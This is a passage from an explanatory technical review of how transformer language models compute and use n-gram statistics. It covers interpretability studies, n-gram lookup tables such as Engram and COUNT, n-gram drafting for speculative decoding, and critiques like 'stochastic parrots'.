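It is also unclear how a large model combines statistics from its training data with information in the prompt. Edelman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Alberto Bietti and colleagues trained transformers on a language that requires both. Most of its symbols follow bigram probabilities that hold throughout the training data, but the symbol after certain trigger symbols is fixed within each sequence and varies between sequences. The trigger therefore signals when to use the prompt. Natural text has no such signal. For example,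 "Captain" may be followed by "Oake" in one sentence and "Cook" in the next.

The tree-structured grammars resemble natural text less. Das and colleagues note that researchers have done little to establish whether such models are relevant to real language. Parley's grammar has eight visible symbols and random rules. A large language model must learn tens of thousands of tokens, in text that also depends on facts, topics and style, so it could learn sentence structure in a different order or by a different method.

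## N-gram computations found inside trained models

Researchers can test whether a transformer computes n-gram statistics internally by reading the weights of an open model, switching off parts of it and seeing how its predictions change. If a small part of a network makes bigram predictions on its own, and the network fails without that part, this is much stronger evidence of an internal bigram computation than a correlation between the outputs of the network and a bigram model. So far, the evidence is strongest for single tokens and pairs of tokens. The same research has also found mechanisms that a table of phrases cannot reproduce.

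### How a small transformer stores bigrams and skip-grams

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. The input embedding turns the current token into the initial list, each layer adds to it, and the output embedding turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores and scaling them to add up to 1 gives the next-token probabilities. Because layers only add to the list, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) was able to split the output of very small transformers into separate contributions.

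Let E be the input embedding and U the output embedding. A transformer with no layers at all computes

scores = U × E × current token

It sees only the current token, so the best it can do is approximate the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. In the toy corpus, the ideal scores after "the" would be ln 3/8 for "cat", ln 2/8 for "dog" and "rug", and ln 1/8 for "mat". With one attention layer, the formula becomes

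scores = U × E × current token + Σ (attention to a token × U × M × E × that token)

The sum runs over all attention heads and all tokens so far, and M is the weights a head applies to the information it copies. The term before the sum is the same as in the transformer with no layers. Elhage and colleagues call it the direct path, and every transformer has one. In larger models, other parts also help predict bigrams, so Elhage and colleagues expect the direct path to supply the bigram predictions those parts miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

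Each term in the sum involves three tokens. An earlier token A and the current token B determine how much attention A gets, while A alone determines which next tokens C become more likely. This is a skip-gram rule, which predicts C when A appeared earlier and B is the current token. One rule found in the weights predicts "nes" after "K" if "Israel" appeared earlier, because the name of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, starts with these two tokens.

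These rules differ from a table of skip-gram counts. A head can learn to attend from "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and to make "mind" and "bay" more likely when it does. This raises the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the effect of "keep" on the next token does not depend on which word is attending to it. A table of counts avoids this error because it has a separate entry for each phrase. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

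Most heads in these models also used much of their capacity for copying, which raises the probability of a token that has already appeared in the prompt. By the group's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied tokens. The rule for copying is in the weights, but the token to copy comes from the prompt, so even a one-layer transformer combines corpus statistics with prompt statistics.

In a model with two attention layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first, which makes induction heads possible. Elhage and colleagues compare this model to a program that runs an algorithm, and a one-layer model to a lookup table. Their models had no feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, which they call a major weakness.

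### Bigram subnetworks

The direct path alone does not hold the bigram table in real models. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) set all the attention and feed-forward weights of three trained transformers to zero, so that the predictions depended almost entirely on the embeddings. The surprisal of these predictions correlated with bigram surprisal at only 0.31 to 0.68.

They then searched for a small set of other weights that would complete the bigram predictions. The method multiplies each weight outside the embeddings by its own number between 0, which removes the weight, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. Training adjusts only these multipliers, to bring the model's output as close as possible to the bigram distribution, with a penalty for every weight kept. It gradually pushes each multiplier towards 0 or 1, and the weights that remain at the end are the bigram subnetwork.

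Chang and Bergen found such subnetworks in all the models they tested, which were versions of Pythia and GPT-2 with up to a billion parameters. The correlation with bigrams stopped improving at around 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. In the billion-parameter Pythia, 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reached a correlation of 0.959. The complete model's correlation was only 0.63, because it also uses the rest of the context. (The 0.17% understates how much of the model is involved, since the embeddings stay on and have about 200 million parameters of their own.)

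A search with this much freedom might create a bigram model instead of finding one. As a check, Chang and Bergen ran it on networks with random weights, without a penalty on size:

| Weights available to the search | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | Retrained GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Random weights | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

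With trained embeddings, random weights worked about as well as trained ones. Much of the bigram information must therefore be in the embeddings, and the search can find weights that extract it in almost any large collection. Without a penalty, the search typically keeps about half of the weights, so this comparison doesn't show whether a random network could contain an equally compact subnetwork.

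Removing the bigram subnetwork gives better evidence that it matters. When Chang and Bergen switched off only this subnetwork, the models' loss rose steeply and their text became a single common token, repeated. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers had almost no effect.

They also searched for the small set of weights that best reproduced the complete model's predictions. When the set had to be very small, its predictions were closer to bigram predictions than to the complete model's. In the billion-parameter Pythia, this set contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, 15 times as much as expected by chance.

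The removal test shows that the model needs these weights, but not that it needs them for bigrams. Most of them are in the first feed-forward layer, and everything the model computes later depends on that layer's output. A model that had lost only its bigram statistics should still use longer phrases instead of repeating one token. A more informative test would check whether removal does the most damage where bigrams predict the text well. Chang and Bergen found that the first layer turns the model's internal representation sharply away from the current token and towards the next one, but they do not claim that a complete model makes a hidden bigram prediction and then refines it.

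The subnetworks also suggest that a model adds to its bigram statistics rather than replacing them, even though its agreement with bigrams peaks early in training and then falls. In the billion-parameter Pythia, the subnetwork matched bigrams best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's agreement had peaked. The subnetwork was still there at the end of training, though it took more weights to reach the same correlation.

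### Why bigrams come first

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out mathematically what the weights of an attention-only transformer should look like shortly after training begins. A network whose weights are close to zero gives every token the same probability. The first training steps correct this even guess, so the output weight from token A to token B grows in proportion to

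(share of positions where B follows A) − (share of A ÷ size of the vocabulary)

The toy corpus has 23 words and a vocabulary of nine, so for "the" and "cat" this is 3/23 − 8/(23 × 9), or about 0.09. For "the" and "chased", which never follows it, it is about −0.04. The output weights therefore start as a table of bigrams in which common words have the largest entries.

The attention weights combine bigrams with two other statistics. One measures how interchangeable two words are, based on the words that come before them. The other measures how often one word appears anywhere before another in a text, which links "fish" to "pond" and "lake" in children's stories. This second statistic can link words that are never next to each other, so even the earliest weights contain more than counts of short phrases.

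Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories, limited to the 3,000 most common words. With a low learning rate, the weights matched the formulas almost perfectly. With a higher rate, the cosine similarity (which is 1 for an exact match up to scale) was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. The experiment covers only the beginning of learning. After the 100 passes, the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for an even guess among 3,000 words, to 5.35, which is equivalent to an even guess among about 210 words.

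In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, relationships between tokens also matched the theory closely at first. The match then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. A bigram subnetwork could still persist, because a few weights can preserve bigram statistics while the layer as a whole changes.

### Neurons that respond to particular tokens

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for n-gram detectors in Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A neuron here is a single unit in a feed-forward layer. In OPT, a neuron's output is exactly zero unless something activates it, which makes it easy to record what does. The researchers ran more than 5 million tokens of text through the models and counted a neuron as a token detector if it met three conditions:

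- One to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
- It activates at least 95% of the time when one of these tokens appears.
- The earlier context makes no difference to this.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token-detecting neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Most of them detect variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Each layer detects mostly different tokens from the layers before it, and together the layers detect more than 10,000 tokens. Some neurons detect trigrams in the same way, each responding to up to 50 of them. Larger models have more detectors of both kinds, and the number of trigrams they detect rises sharply at 30 billion parameters.

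Voita and colleagues calculated which tokens a detector's output makes more or less likely. A neuron that detects "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and one that detects "school" promotes "district", all plausible next words, as in a bigram table. Both neurons also suppress the words they detect, as do more than 80% of all token detectors. The researchers interpret this as the network removing information about the current token before predicting the next one.

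*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* cites these neurons and the bigram subnetworks as evidence that transformers still calculate n-gram probabilities. The neuron evidence does not fully support this claim. Voita and colleagues showed that some neurons link a token to likely successors, but they did not compare the strength of these links with corpus counts or switch the neurons off. Their method also detects only information held by a single neuron, so it would miss phrases represented across many neurons, and the models may represent most phrases this way.

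### Reading tables from larger models

Attention-only transformers are simple enough that Elhage and colleagues could split their output exactly. Feed-forward layers make this harder because the effect of one contribution depends on the others. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, approximate these layers with a generalised form of Taylor series, which gives a separate term for each path through the network plus a remainder. They can produce a table of bigram scores without using any text by keeping only the paths that avoid attention and running every token in the vocabulary through them.

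Chen and colleagues applied the method to models with 7 billion parameters, several times larger than those in which Chang and Bergen found subnetworks. Early in the training of OLMo, the highest-scoring pairs were nonsense such as "ICU" followed by "irling". Later, the highest-scoring pairs included "at least", and the top ten stabilized after about 200,000 of 555,000 training steps. In Llama-2, the method assigned 3.4% of the probability to token pairs with toxic meanings both before and after the training that turned the model into a chat assistant, although the model's score on a test of toxic output fell from 21 to 0. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chat model still contains this knowledge but does not show it in its output.

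However, the remainder does not generally shrink to zero, even with more terms in the series, so the tables can differ considerably from the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues describe the expansion as a way to rewrite the network rather than approximate it.

Their removal tests gave mixed results. Switching off one feed-forward layer in Llama-2 lowered the scores for the suffixes "-ing" and "-ity" by about 10 and 12, a very large effect. Switching off attention heads in OLMo that seemed to store trigrams had much less effect, lowering the score for phrases like "into account" by just 0.0001. The group suggests that other parts of the network make the same prediction, in which case the head's weights store the trigram but the model hardly depends on them for it. The study did not test sequences longer than trigrams.

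### Skip-gram rules in attention

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe the attention heads of GPT-2 small with explicit rules. The raw numbers inside the network, called activations, are hard to read, so they first used sparse autoencoders to break them into more readable units. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to express each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, have a recognisable meaning, such as "this token is part of a web address". The group used one dictionary for the inputs to attention and trained another for the output of each head.

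They then rewrote the attention formula in terms of features. How active an output feature is depends on two scores:

- The attention score shows how strongly a feature of the current token attends to a feature of an earlier token.
- The value score shows how much that earlier feature raises or lowers the output feature.

When both scores are positive, the result is a skip-gram rule. For example, one output feature in the first layer activates at "then" when "If" came earlier. These rules resemble those Elhage and colleagues derived, but they use features instead of tokens, so one rule can cover a group of related words.

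For most features, about 100 rules were enough to predict fairly well when the feature was active. The fit was worse in higher layers, where more rules were needed. The test was rather easy, because it compared the passages that activated a feature most strongly with random passages that did not activate it at all. Random text contains few near misses, such as "then" without an earlier "If". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes false positives hard to detect.

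### Suppression and counting

Attention weights always add up to 1, so a token that attracts attention takes it away from others. Suppose a feature marks the end of a web address, and "com" normally gives 80% of its attention to an earlier "://". This means "://" has a relative weight of 4 and everything else a total of 1. If "twitter" appears with a relative weight of 15, the share for "://" falls to 4/20, or 20%. The feature becomes much weaker even if "twitter" contributes nothing to it directly.

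Friedman and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that marks web addresses except those that contain "twitter". The value score for "twitter" is almost zero (−0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://"), but "twitter" attracts more attention than "://", which weakens the feature. They call this an absence rule. One passage of the paper reports such rules for over a fourth of first-layer features, while another says over a third, and the share rises in higher layers. They also tested some of the rules by inserting the suppressing word at the start of a text. This weakened the feature, and more copies of the word weakened it further.

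A plain skip-gram table cannot express this, because each of its entries makes a fixed contribution. In the example, "twitter" lowers the feature by 0.6 if "://" is present and has no effect otherwise. A longer rule could cover this combination, but almost any word in the text can reduce the attention that other words receive, so there would soon be too many combinations to manage. People are also likely to miss absence rules, since they usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

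Counting is also a problem for phrase tables, because an n-gram rule depends on which tokens are in which positions. Suppose an attention head gives the marker at the start of a text a weight of 4 and each occurrence of "games" a weight of 1. One occurrence then gets 20% of the attention, two get 33% together, three get 43% and four get 50%. A feature that requires at least 40% becomes active only at the third occurrence, wherever the three words are, while an n-gram rule would need a separate pattern for every possible arrangement. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature in GPT-2 small that tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times, but they give only a few examples of counting and do not estimate how common counting is.

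None of this shows what share of GPT-2's next-token predictions the rules would reproduce, because they describe when a feature is active, and later layers combine that feature with many others. A complete description would also need almost 30 million rules, assuming 100 for each of the 2,048 dictionary entries in each of the model's 144 attention heads, and that excludes the feed-forward layers. The rules also depend on the dictionary. The same head could need more or fewer rules with different features, and Friedman and colleagues suggest learning the dictionary and the rules together.

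A learned dictionary may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons can describe a model's computations as compactly as sparse autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found small groups of neurons that represent the step from the city to its state, and changing the activity of these neurons changed the answer. A model could in principle answer from a stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin", much like a skip-gram rule, but that link would not pass through the state. So for these questions the model was doing more than looking up a pair of words.

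## Adding n-gram tables to language models

Researchers can add an n-gram table to a trained transformer, rather than look for n-gram statistics inside it, and measure how much its predictions improve. Tables have improved even fairly large models, which would not happen if the models had already captured everything that phrase counts offer. A table could replace most of a transformer if n-grams were most of what the transformer did, but tables have replaced only part of the weights.

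### Mixing predictions at the output

The simplest method runs an n-gram model alongside a transformer and takes a weighted average of their probabilities:

P(w) = λ × P∞(w) + (1 − λ) × P(w, transformer)

Liu and colleagues used this formula to add the ∞-gram model to existing transformers. They tuned λ on validation text, with one value for sparse estimates and another for the rest. They express the improvement as the share of the gap between the transformer's perplexity and 1, which is a perfect score. These are some of their results on the Pile's test text, with counts from the Pile's training text:

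| Model | Perplexity alone | With the ∞-gram model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 22.86 | 13.58 | 42% |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 14.61 | 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 14.08 | 10.79 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 8.61 | 7.36 | 16% |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 | 12% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 12% |

GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, the same corpus that supplied the counts. The two GPT-Neo models gained about half as much as the GPT-2 models closest to them in size, so a good part of GPT-2's gain probably came from text it had never seen. But the models trained on the Pile still gained 12–25%, so the counts still held information that the models had not learned. Adding counts from RedPajama to the table raised the gain for the largest Llama-2 to 19%, and the 13-billion-parameter version with the table had a lower perplexity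 (4.42) than the 70-billion-parameter version without it.

Adding an n-gram table can improve perplexity a lot even if the table helps with only a few tokens. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the transformer gives the actual next token a probability of 0.01. If the table gives it 1, the mixture gives it 0.109, and the loss on that token falls by 2.4. If the table gives it 0, the transformer's probability shrinks by a tenth, and the loss rises by only 0.1. One such correct guess therefore offsets more than 20 wrong ones. The 12% gain for the largest Llama-2 is a fall of about 0.1 in the average loss, which a handful of these correct guesses per hundred tokens could produce.

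Wrong predictions do much more harm when the mixture generates text than when it scores human writing. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing might not help open-ended generation and could even harm it, because the ∞-gram model sometimes predicts an irrelevant token that makes the text digress. When a model only scores human writing, a wrong prediction doesn't change the text that comes next. During generation with λ at 0.1, if the table has only one continuation, the mixture produces that token at least a tenth of the time, even if it makes little sense, and the model has to continue from it.

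Earlier attempts to combine n-gram and neural models had mixed results. According to Liu and colleagues, Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2020 that adding an n-gram model did not substantially improve a transformer's perplexity. In 2022, Huayang Li and colleagues trained a neural model to complement an n-gram model, and the two together did better than a neural model alone. Both groups used about 100 million tokens of reference text and neural models with at most 250 million parameters. The Pile index is more than 3,000 times larger and has no limit on phrase length, so it contains many more long matches with new text. This probably explains much of the difference from the 2020 result.

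### Engram

Mixing at the output combines a finished n-gram prediction with the network's own. Another method adds information about the latest phrase at an earlier stage, so that the network can learn when to use it. Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026, uses this method. At each position, it looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens in large tables. Each row is a list of numbers that the model learns during training, like its other weights, so the numbers need not resemble counts.

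There are too many possible phrases to give each its own row, so a hash function (a fixed calculation on the token numbers) assigns phrases to rows. In a simple version, the nine words of the toy corpus are numbered alphabetically, from 0 for "cat" to 8 for "the". "On the" becomes 4 × 9 + 8 = 44, and "the rug" becomes 8 × 9 + 5 = 77. In a table with 11 rows, the row is the remainder after dividing by 11. That is 0 for both phrases, so they share a row. In a table with 13 rows, the remainders are 5 and 12, so the phrases get separate rows. Engram uses eight tables for each phrase length, and two phrases that share a row in one table will usually have separate rows in the others.

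A gate then compares the retrieved rows with the network's current representation of the text, which already includes information from earlier tokens, and produces a number between 0 and 1. Engram multiplies the retrieved information by this number before adding it to the representation. In examples from *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the number is high at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

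The main test of Engram compared two mixture-of-experts models, which split the feed-forward layers into many blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Each model had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion of them per token. One had fewer experts and put the 5.7 billion parameters this saved into Engram tables. Both trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

| Test | Without tables | With tables |
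|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile | 1.960 | 1.950 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Questions about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 19.2% | 19.4% |

Adding a lookup table improved reasoning more than trivia, although one would expect it to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers having less to do. An ordinary transformer has to build up the meaning of a phrase over several layers. In an example they take from earlier research, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represents Wales as a country, then as a royal title, and identifies Diana only at the sixth layer. A lookup could supply the meaning of the phrase almost immediately and leave the later layers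 free for other work.

Two measurements support the explanation. When Cheng and colleagues converted the representation after each layer directly into a prediction, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final one in the Engram model than in the model without tables. For named entities, the representations at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at roughly layer 12 of the other model, and they conclude that the tables effectively make the network deeper. But a phrase lookup should help most with names, so the gain in depth may be smaller for other tokens. The similarity also doesn't show that the extra depth improved the reasoning scores.

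They also propose that the tables free attention to handle distant text. In a test of retrieving several facts from a long text, the Engram model found 97.0% of them and the other model found 84.2%, when both had reached the same loss before training on long documents.

Another experiment varied how much of the model the tables replaced. In models with up to 10 billion parameters, the loss was lowest when the tables received 20–25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token. With about 60%, the model did roughly as well as one without tables. Cheng and colleagues conclude that memory cannot replace computation. The result is evidence against the idea that n-gram lookup is most of what a transformer does, especially since the tables replaced only idle experts and left attention and the computation done for each token unchanged.

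### Released models with n-gram tables

At least three Chinese companies have released models with learned n-gram tables:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Share in n-gram tables | Where the lookup enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | Meituan | 68.5 billion | over 40% | input |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 748 billion | 26% | layers 2 and 15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 176 billion | 29% | layer 2 |

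LongCat's version has no gate and averages the retrieved rows with the ordinary input embedding. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, by LongCat's developers Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), advises against giving the tables more than half of all parameters, because beyond that point adding experts reduces the loss more. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that uses Engram with phrases of two to four tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with a similar gated lookup for phrases of two or three tokens.

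Hardware prices, as well as the statistics of language, help explain why n-gram tables have spread. DeepSeek's tables take up 203 gigabytes, but generating one token in each of 128 conversations requires less than a megabyte from each layer's table, according to *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (Huang and Liu, 2026). The tokens alone determine which rows are needed, so the program can fetch those rows in advance from ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than memory on the processor that runs the network.

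In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of the n-gram tables to zero in two models that use them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy on PopQA fell from 52% to 16%, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's fell from 40% to 27%. Their scores on trivia questions fell by 14 and 10 percentage points, respectively. Cheng and colleagues had run the same test on their own model, which kept 29% of its trivia score but 93% of its score on a reading test where the answers are in the passage.

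The losses from zeroing the tables show where a model stores its facts, but they don't show that it needed the tables to learn them, because the tables were present throughout its training. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained without tables scored only 1.9 points lower on trivia and 0.2 points lower on PopQA than the one with tables, so it had learned nearly as many facts and stored them in its other weights.

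The tables also matter most for phrases where n-gram counts would be least reliable. Chen and colleagues recorded the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash during thousands of PopQA questions and estimated how much each lookup contributed. In the earlier of the two table layers, word pairs that occurred more than 1,000 times in a sample of web text made up 32% of the two-token lookups but less than 4% of the total contribution. Pairs that never occurred in the sample made up 14% of lookups and 23% of the contribution. (The sample had only 115 million tokens, while the model trained on 45 trillion, so a pair missing from the sample may still have been quite common in training.)

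One of the questions was "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" The gate was nearly closed at "The" and most open at the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers". With a heavily compressed copy of the tables, the model named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. The question mark after "Pianoplayers" is easy to predict without a table, but the table rows for "Pianoplayers" help the model produce a name several tokens later. A learned n-gram table can thus help retrieve a fact associated with a phrase, which is very different from predicting the next token from how often it followed the phrase.

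The gate's response to an n-gram also depends on context. In the later table layer, the gate responded more than 50 times as strongly to "a good" in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason", measured by the sum of the squared gate values. The table rows were the same in both cases, so the rest of the network determined how much they contributed.

### Plain counts as an input

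COUNT, a method from October 2026, is closer to a classical n-gram model because its tables contain only corpus counts. For common phrases of up to six tokens, the table lists the most frequent next tokens with their stupid-backoff scores. COUNT turns each phrase's entry into a vector by adding up the output embeddings of the listed tokens, weighted by their scores. In the toy corpus, the vector for "on the" would be mostly 2/3 of the output embedding for "rug" plus 1/3 of the one for "mat". COUNT averages the vectors for matching phrases of different lengths and adds the average to the input embedding. This gives the network an n-gram prediction from the first layer onwards, and training determines how the network uses it.

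Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, trained transformers with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with and without these inputs. They then fitted curves to the results to estimate how much more compute an ordinary transformer would need to do as well:

| Measure | Extra compute needed without COUNT |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary text from 11 sources | 46–89% |
| Loss on the correct answers to 74 sets of tasks | 6–56% |

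The tasks included science questions, programming and mathematics. Perhaps phrase counts help with the many routine tokens in running text, while the answer to a question depends more on information elsewhere in the prompt. This would fit the Qwen team's finding that larger n-gram tables kept lowering the loss after task accuracy had stopped improving.

Extra compute is an indirect measure, though, because it also depends on how quickly each loss falls as compute grows. Suppose that doubling the compute lowers the loss on text by 0.1 and the loss on tasks by 0.2. The same improvement of 0.05 would then be worth 41% more compute on text but only 19% on tasks. Engram also shows nearly the opposite pattern, with a tiny improvement in loss on the Pile and gains of several points on many tasks. Engram's baseline used the same number of parameters for additional experts, which also lower the loss,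 whereas COUNT's baseline got nothing in place of the table. The difference between text and tasks may therefore depend on the design of the table and the comparison, as well as on what n-grams can do.

Some of COUNT's gain must come from its tables covering much more text than the networks were trained on. The counts come from a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens, while the largest model trained on about 50 billion. The smaller gains for Pile-trained models in the infini-gram experiments suggest that a network trained on all 6 trillion tokens might have learned many of the same statistics by itself.

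Magnusson and colleagues also tried mixing the same counts into the output, which improved predictions less than using them as an input. A 190-million-parameter model trained with this mixture did no better than one that had it added after training. This is probably because a network can learn to correct or ignore a poor n-gram prediction at its input, but has no layers left to correct one at its output.

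COUNT also allows an unusually direct test of whether a network uses the statistics it receives, because researchers can change its table without retraining the network. Magnusson and colleagues blended in counts from mathematical, biomedical or legal text, with a weight of one quarter, and in all three cases the billion-parameter model's loss fell on tasks from that field. When they used smaller general tables, the model's advantage over an ordinary transformer shrank gradually. The network had evidently learned a general way to use next-token counts, since it could use counts that were not in its training.

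### What a gain measures

Adding information about recent phrases can improve a model even if the information contains no corpus statistics. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) averages the input embeddings of the last few tokens and adds the result to some of the later layers of a trained model, more or less strongly depending on how similar the average is to the model's current representation. The method uses no n-gram table and requires no further training. It raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points in all six models, with the largest single gain, 6.6 points, on a set of difficult science questions. Scores on PopQA rose by at most 0.3 points, as one would expect from a method that adds no facts.

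These gains are small, and some may be noise. But if they are real, part of the benefit of Engram or COUNT could also come from giving later computations easier access to the most recent tokens. Comparing each table with a version whose rows were shuffled between phrases before training would help separate the two effects.

The size of a gain is also a poor measure of what share of a transformer's predictions n-grams explain. A transformer that reproduced the counts perfectly would gain nothing from a table, and neither might one that had learned a better way to predict than counts. The largest Llama-2 gained less than the small GPT-2 models, which could mean that it had learned more phrase statistics or that it relied on them less. A gain does show that phrase lookup is useful for prediction and that the network had not already learned all of it, presumably because learning it takes a lot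 of data and parameters.

### Drafting text with n-grams

N-gram models can also speed up a language model without changing its output. A transformer normally needs one pass for each new token, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass. In speculative decoding, a faster method drafts the next few tokens, and the large model keeps them up to the first one it rejects. The draft can come from a text search instead of a second neural network. Prompt lookup searches the prompt for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copies what followed. Retrieval-based drafting searches a separate collection of text, and suffix-based drafting looks for the longest match, much as the ∞-gram model does.

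The share of drafted tokens that the large model accepts is a direct measure of agreement. Under greedy decoding, the model accepts a token only if it is its own top prediction, so the acceptance rate for the first drafted token is the top-1 agreement. Under random sampling, let p be the large model's probability for a drafted token and q the drafter's. The standard rule accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. The average acceptance rate is then

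Σ min(p, q) = 1 − total variation distance

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. In an earlier example, a transformer gave "rug" 0.6, "mat" 0.3 and "cat" 0.1, while the counts after "on the" gave "rug" 2/3 and "mat" 1/3. The smaller values add up to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the transformer would accept 90% of the tokens drafted from those counts.

This makes it possible to convert Nguyen's results into acceptance rates. If backoff with up to seven tokens of context had drafted one token at every position, the transformers would have accepted the following shares:

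| Text | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 57% | 53% |
| Wikipedia | 44% | 40% |

Those transformers were small, but the infini-gram results for greedily decoded text suggest a figure of around half for Llama-2 as well. The model accepts a smaller share of the tokens in longer drafts, because a token counts only if all those before it were accepted. At a constant acceptance rate of 50%, a draft of four tokens yields fewer than one accepted token on average. A practical system can avoid many rejections by drafting only when it finds a long match, since long matches predict the next token much more reliably. Its acceptance rate then covers only the positions where it drafted, so it can be far higher than the agreement across a whole text.

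How often a match is available depends heavily on the type of text. Huang and Liu replayed recorded sessions through DeepSeek's table lookup and measured how often a generated token completed a two- to four-token phrase whose row was still in a cache of recently used rows. With a cache of a million rows, this happened in 74% of lookups for coding agents and 35% for chat. In these cases, the generated token had recently followed the same words, so a search of recent text could have proposed it. Agents repeat file names, code and the output of their tools, which should make their text much easier to draft than conversation.

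Huang and Liu also tried using prompt lookup to guess which table rows a model would need next, so that the program could fetch them early. This recovered only 2–7% of lookups, because prompt lookup mostly failed on the same new phrases that were missing from the cache. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a separately trained module called DSpark for its speculative decoding.

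## Predictions that corpus counts cannot supply

When a transformer rejects a token drafted from n-gram counts, the rejection alone does not show why. The network may have used a word from earlier in the sentence, or it may have learned a rare phrase badly. The difference matters because critics of language models sometimes use "n-gram" as shorthand for a system that cannot reason or understand.

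### "N-gram models on steroids" and "stochastic parrots"

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". According to a footnote, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, predicts each token from about 3,000 earlier ones, which makes it roughly a 3001-gram model. In this broad sense, any transformer with a limited context window is an n-gram model, so comparing its predictions with phrase counts could not refute the description.

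Kambhampati's more substantial claim is that language models perform "approximate retrieval", meaning they reconstruct a likely completion word by word, with no guarantee that it matches a stored answer or is correct. The main evidence comes from Blocks World, a standard set of planning problems. GPT-4 solved about 30% of them, but its accuracy collapsed when Kambhampati's group gave the objects and actions unfamiliar names. Renaming doesn't hinder ordinary planning programs, because the logic of the problem stays the same. Kambhampati's *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that language models suggest plans for other programs to check, and credits the models' "underlying n-gram nature" with making them good at analogies.

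The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the risks of ever larger models. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilistic information about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender quotes this definition in *Stochastic Parrots*, a later set of questions and answers. Bender applies the phrase to what large language models do when people use them to produce text, and denies ever saying that AI is a stochastic parrot. The underlying argument, which Bender gives in lecture slides, is that a model trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning.

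N-gram comparisons can test only part of this. If "stitching together" meant joining exact phrases according to their frequency, the results so far would count against it, since a backoff rule matched only 44% of a transformer's top predictions on Wikipedia. But Bender's definition does not limit the probabilistic information to phrase counts. Approximate retrieval is easier to test by altering familiar problems than by counting phrases. The claim about meaning largely can't be tested this way, because it depends on what counts as meaning and whether text alone could supply it.

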